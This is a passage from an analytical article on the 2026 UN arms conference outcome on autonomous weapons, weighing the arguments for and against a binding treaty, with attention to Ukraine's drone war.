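The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls this result non-committal. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended it as a "significant step forward". He is partly right, because the group now has to produce an instrument, but Russia and the United States can still block it in 2028.

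States did not vote, so the best measure of support is a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The group published it as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its members.

### Would a treaty help?

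The case for a treaty starts from what a weapon's user knows. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who launch autonomous weapons will probably not know what the weapons will strike, or when and where. If so, they can't weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, as the duty of proportionality requires. The argument is strong against a drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank, but much weaker against Auterion's strike kit, whose user has just marked a particular vehicle.

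The treaty that the ICRC and the UN want would probably not affect the kit, even when a pilot marks a soldier, because a person has chosen the target. It would prohibit a swarm that hunted for soldiers by itself. The ban could become a serious restriction, since Ukraine aims many of its drone strikes at soldiers.

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, say existing law is enough. The strongest version of their case is that the law of war regulates what attackers do, whatever weapon they use. A commander who releases a drone without knowing what it will hit is already breaking the rules on distinction and precautions, so a new treaty would add little. It might also prohibit weapons that turn out to make fewer mistakes than tired pilots with bad cameras.

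The weakness of this answer is that states don't agree on what existing law requires of someone who uses such a weapon, including how long a drone may fly without a link and how many targets one person may approve at once. Armies can answer these questions very differently and all say they are complying. A treaty could set limits on time, area and type of target, which a commander could follow more easily than a general duty to do what is feasible.

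A better objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce. A single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for a click, and inspectors could not find that setting in the wreckage. Countries can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened, as several European states have recently done with the landmine ban because of Russia. But arms bans can influence armies without inspections. CCW members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, and armies have largely kept to the ban. Unlike drones in Ukraine, however, those lasers were never essential to any country's defence.

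Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister responsible for Ukraine's drone programme, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". According to CSIS, Ukraine is under pressure to automate because a single FPV strike occupies three to six people, all within reach of Russian weapons, and Russia has far more people to lose. Ukraine will therefore find it hard to accept limits on autonomous weapons that Russia ignores.

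Bondar and Mande also argue that Russia is ahead, but their evidence is less clear than their conclusion. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and later that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". They are referring to the V2U, a Russian drone that they say has come closest to end-to-end autonomy.

Much of what Ukraine needs does not require software to choose targets, because terminal guidance and swarming can both work with targets that a person has marked. The argument for letting software choose is strongest where Russian jamming starts at the front line and keeps the pilot from marking a target, so that only a drone that can find its own would be useful. Ukraine also has a particular reason to be careful with such drones, because most civilians near the front are Ukrainian.
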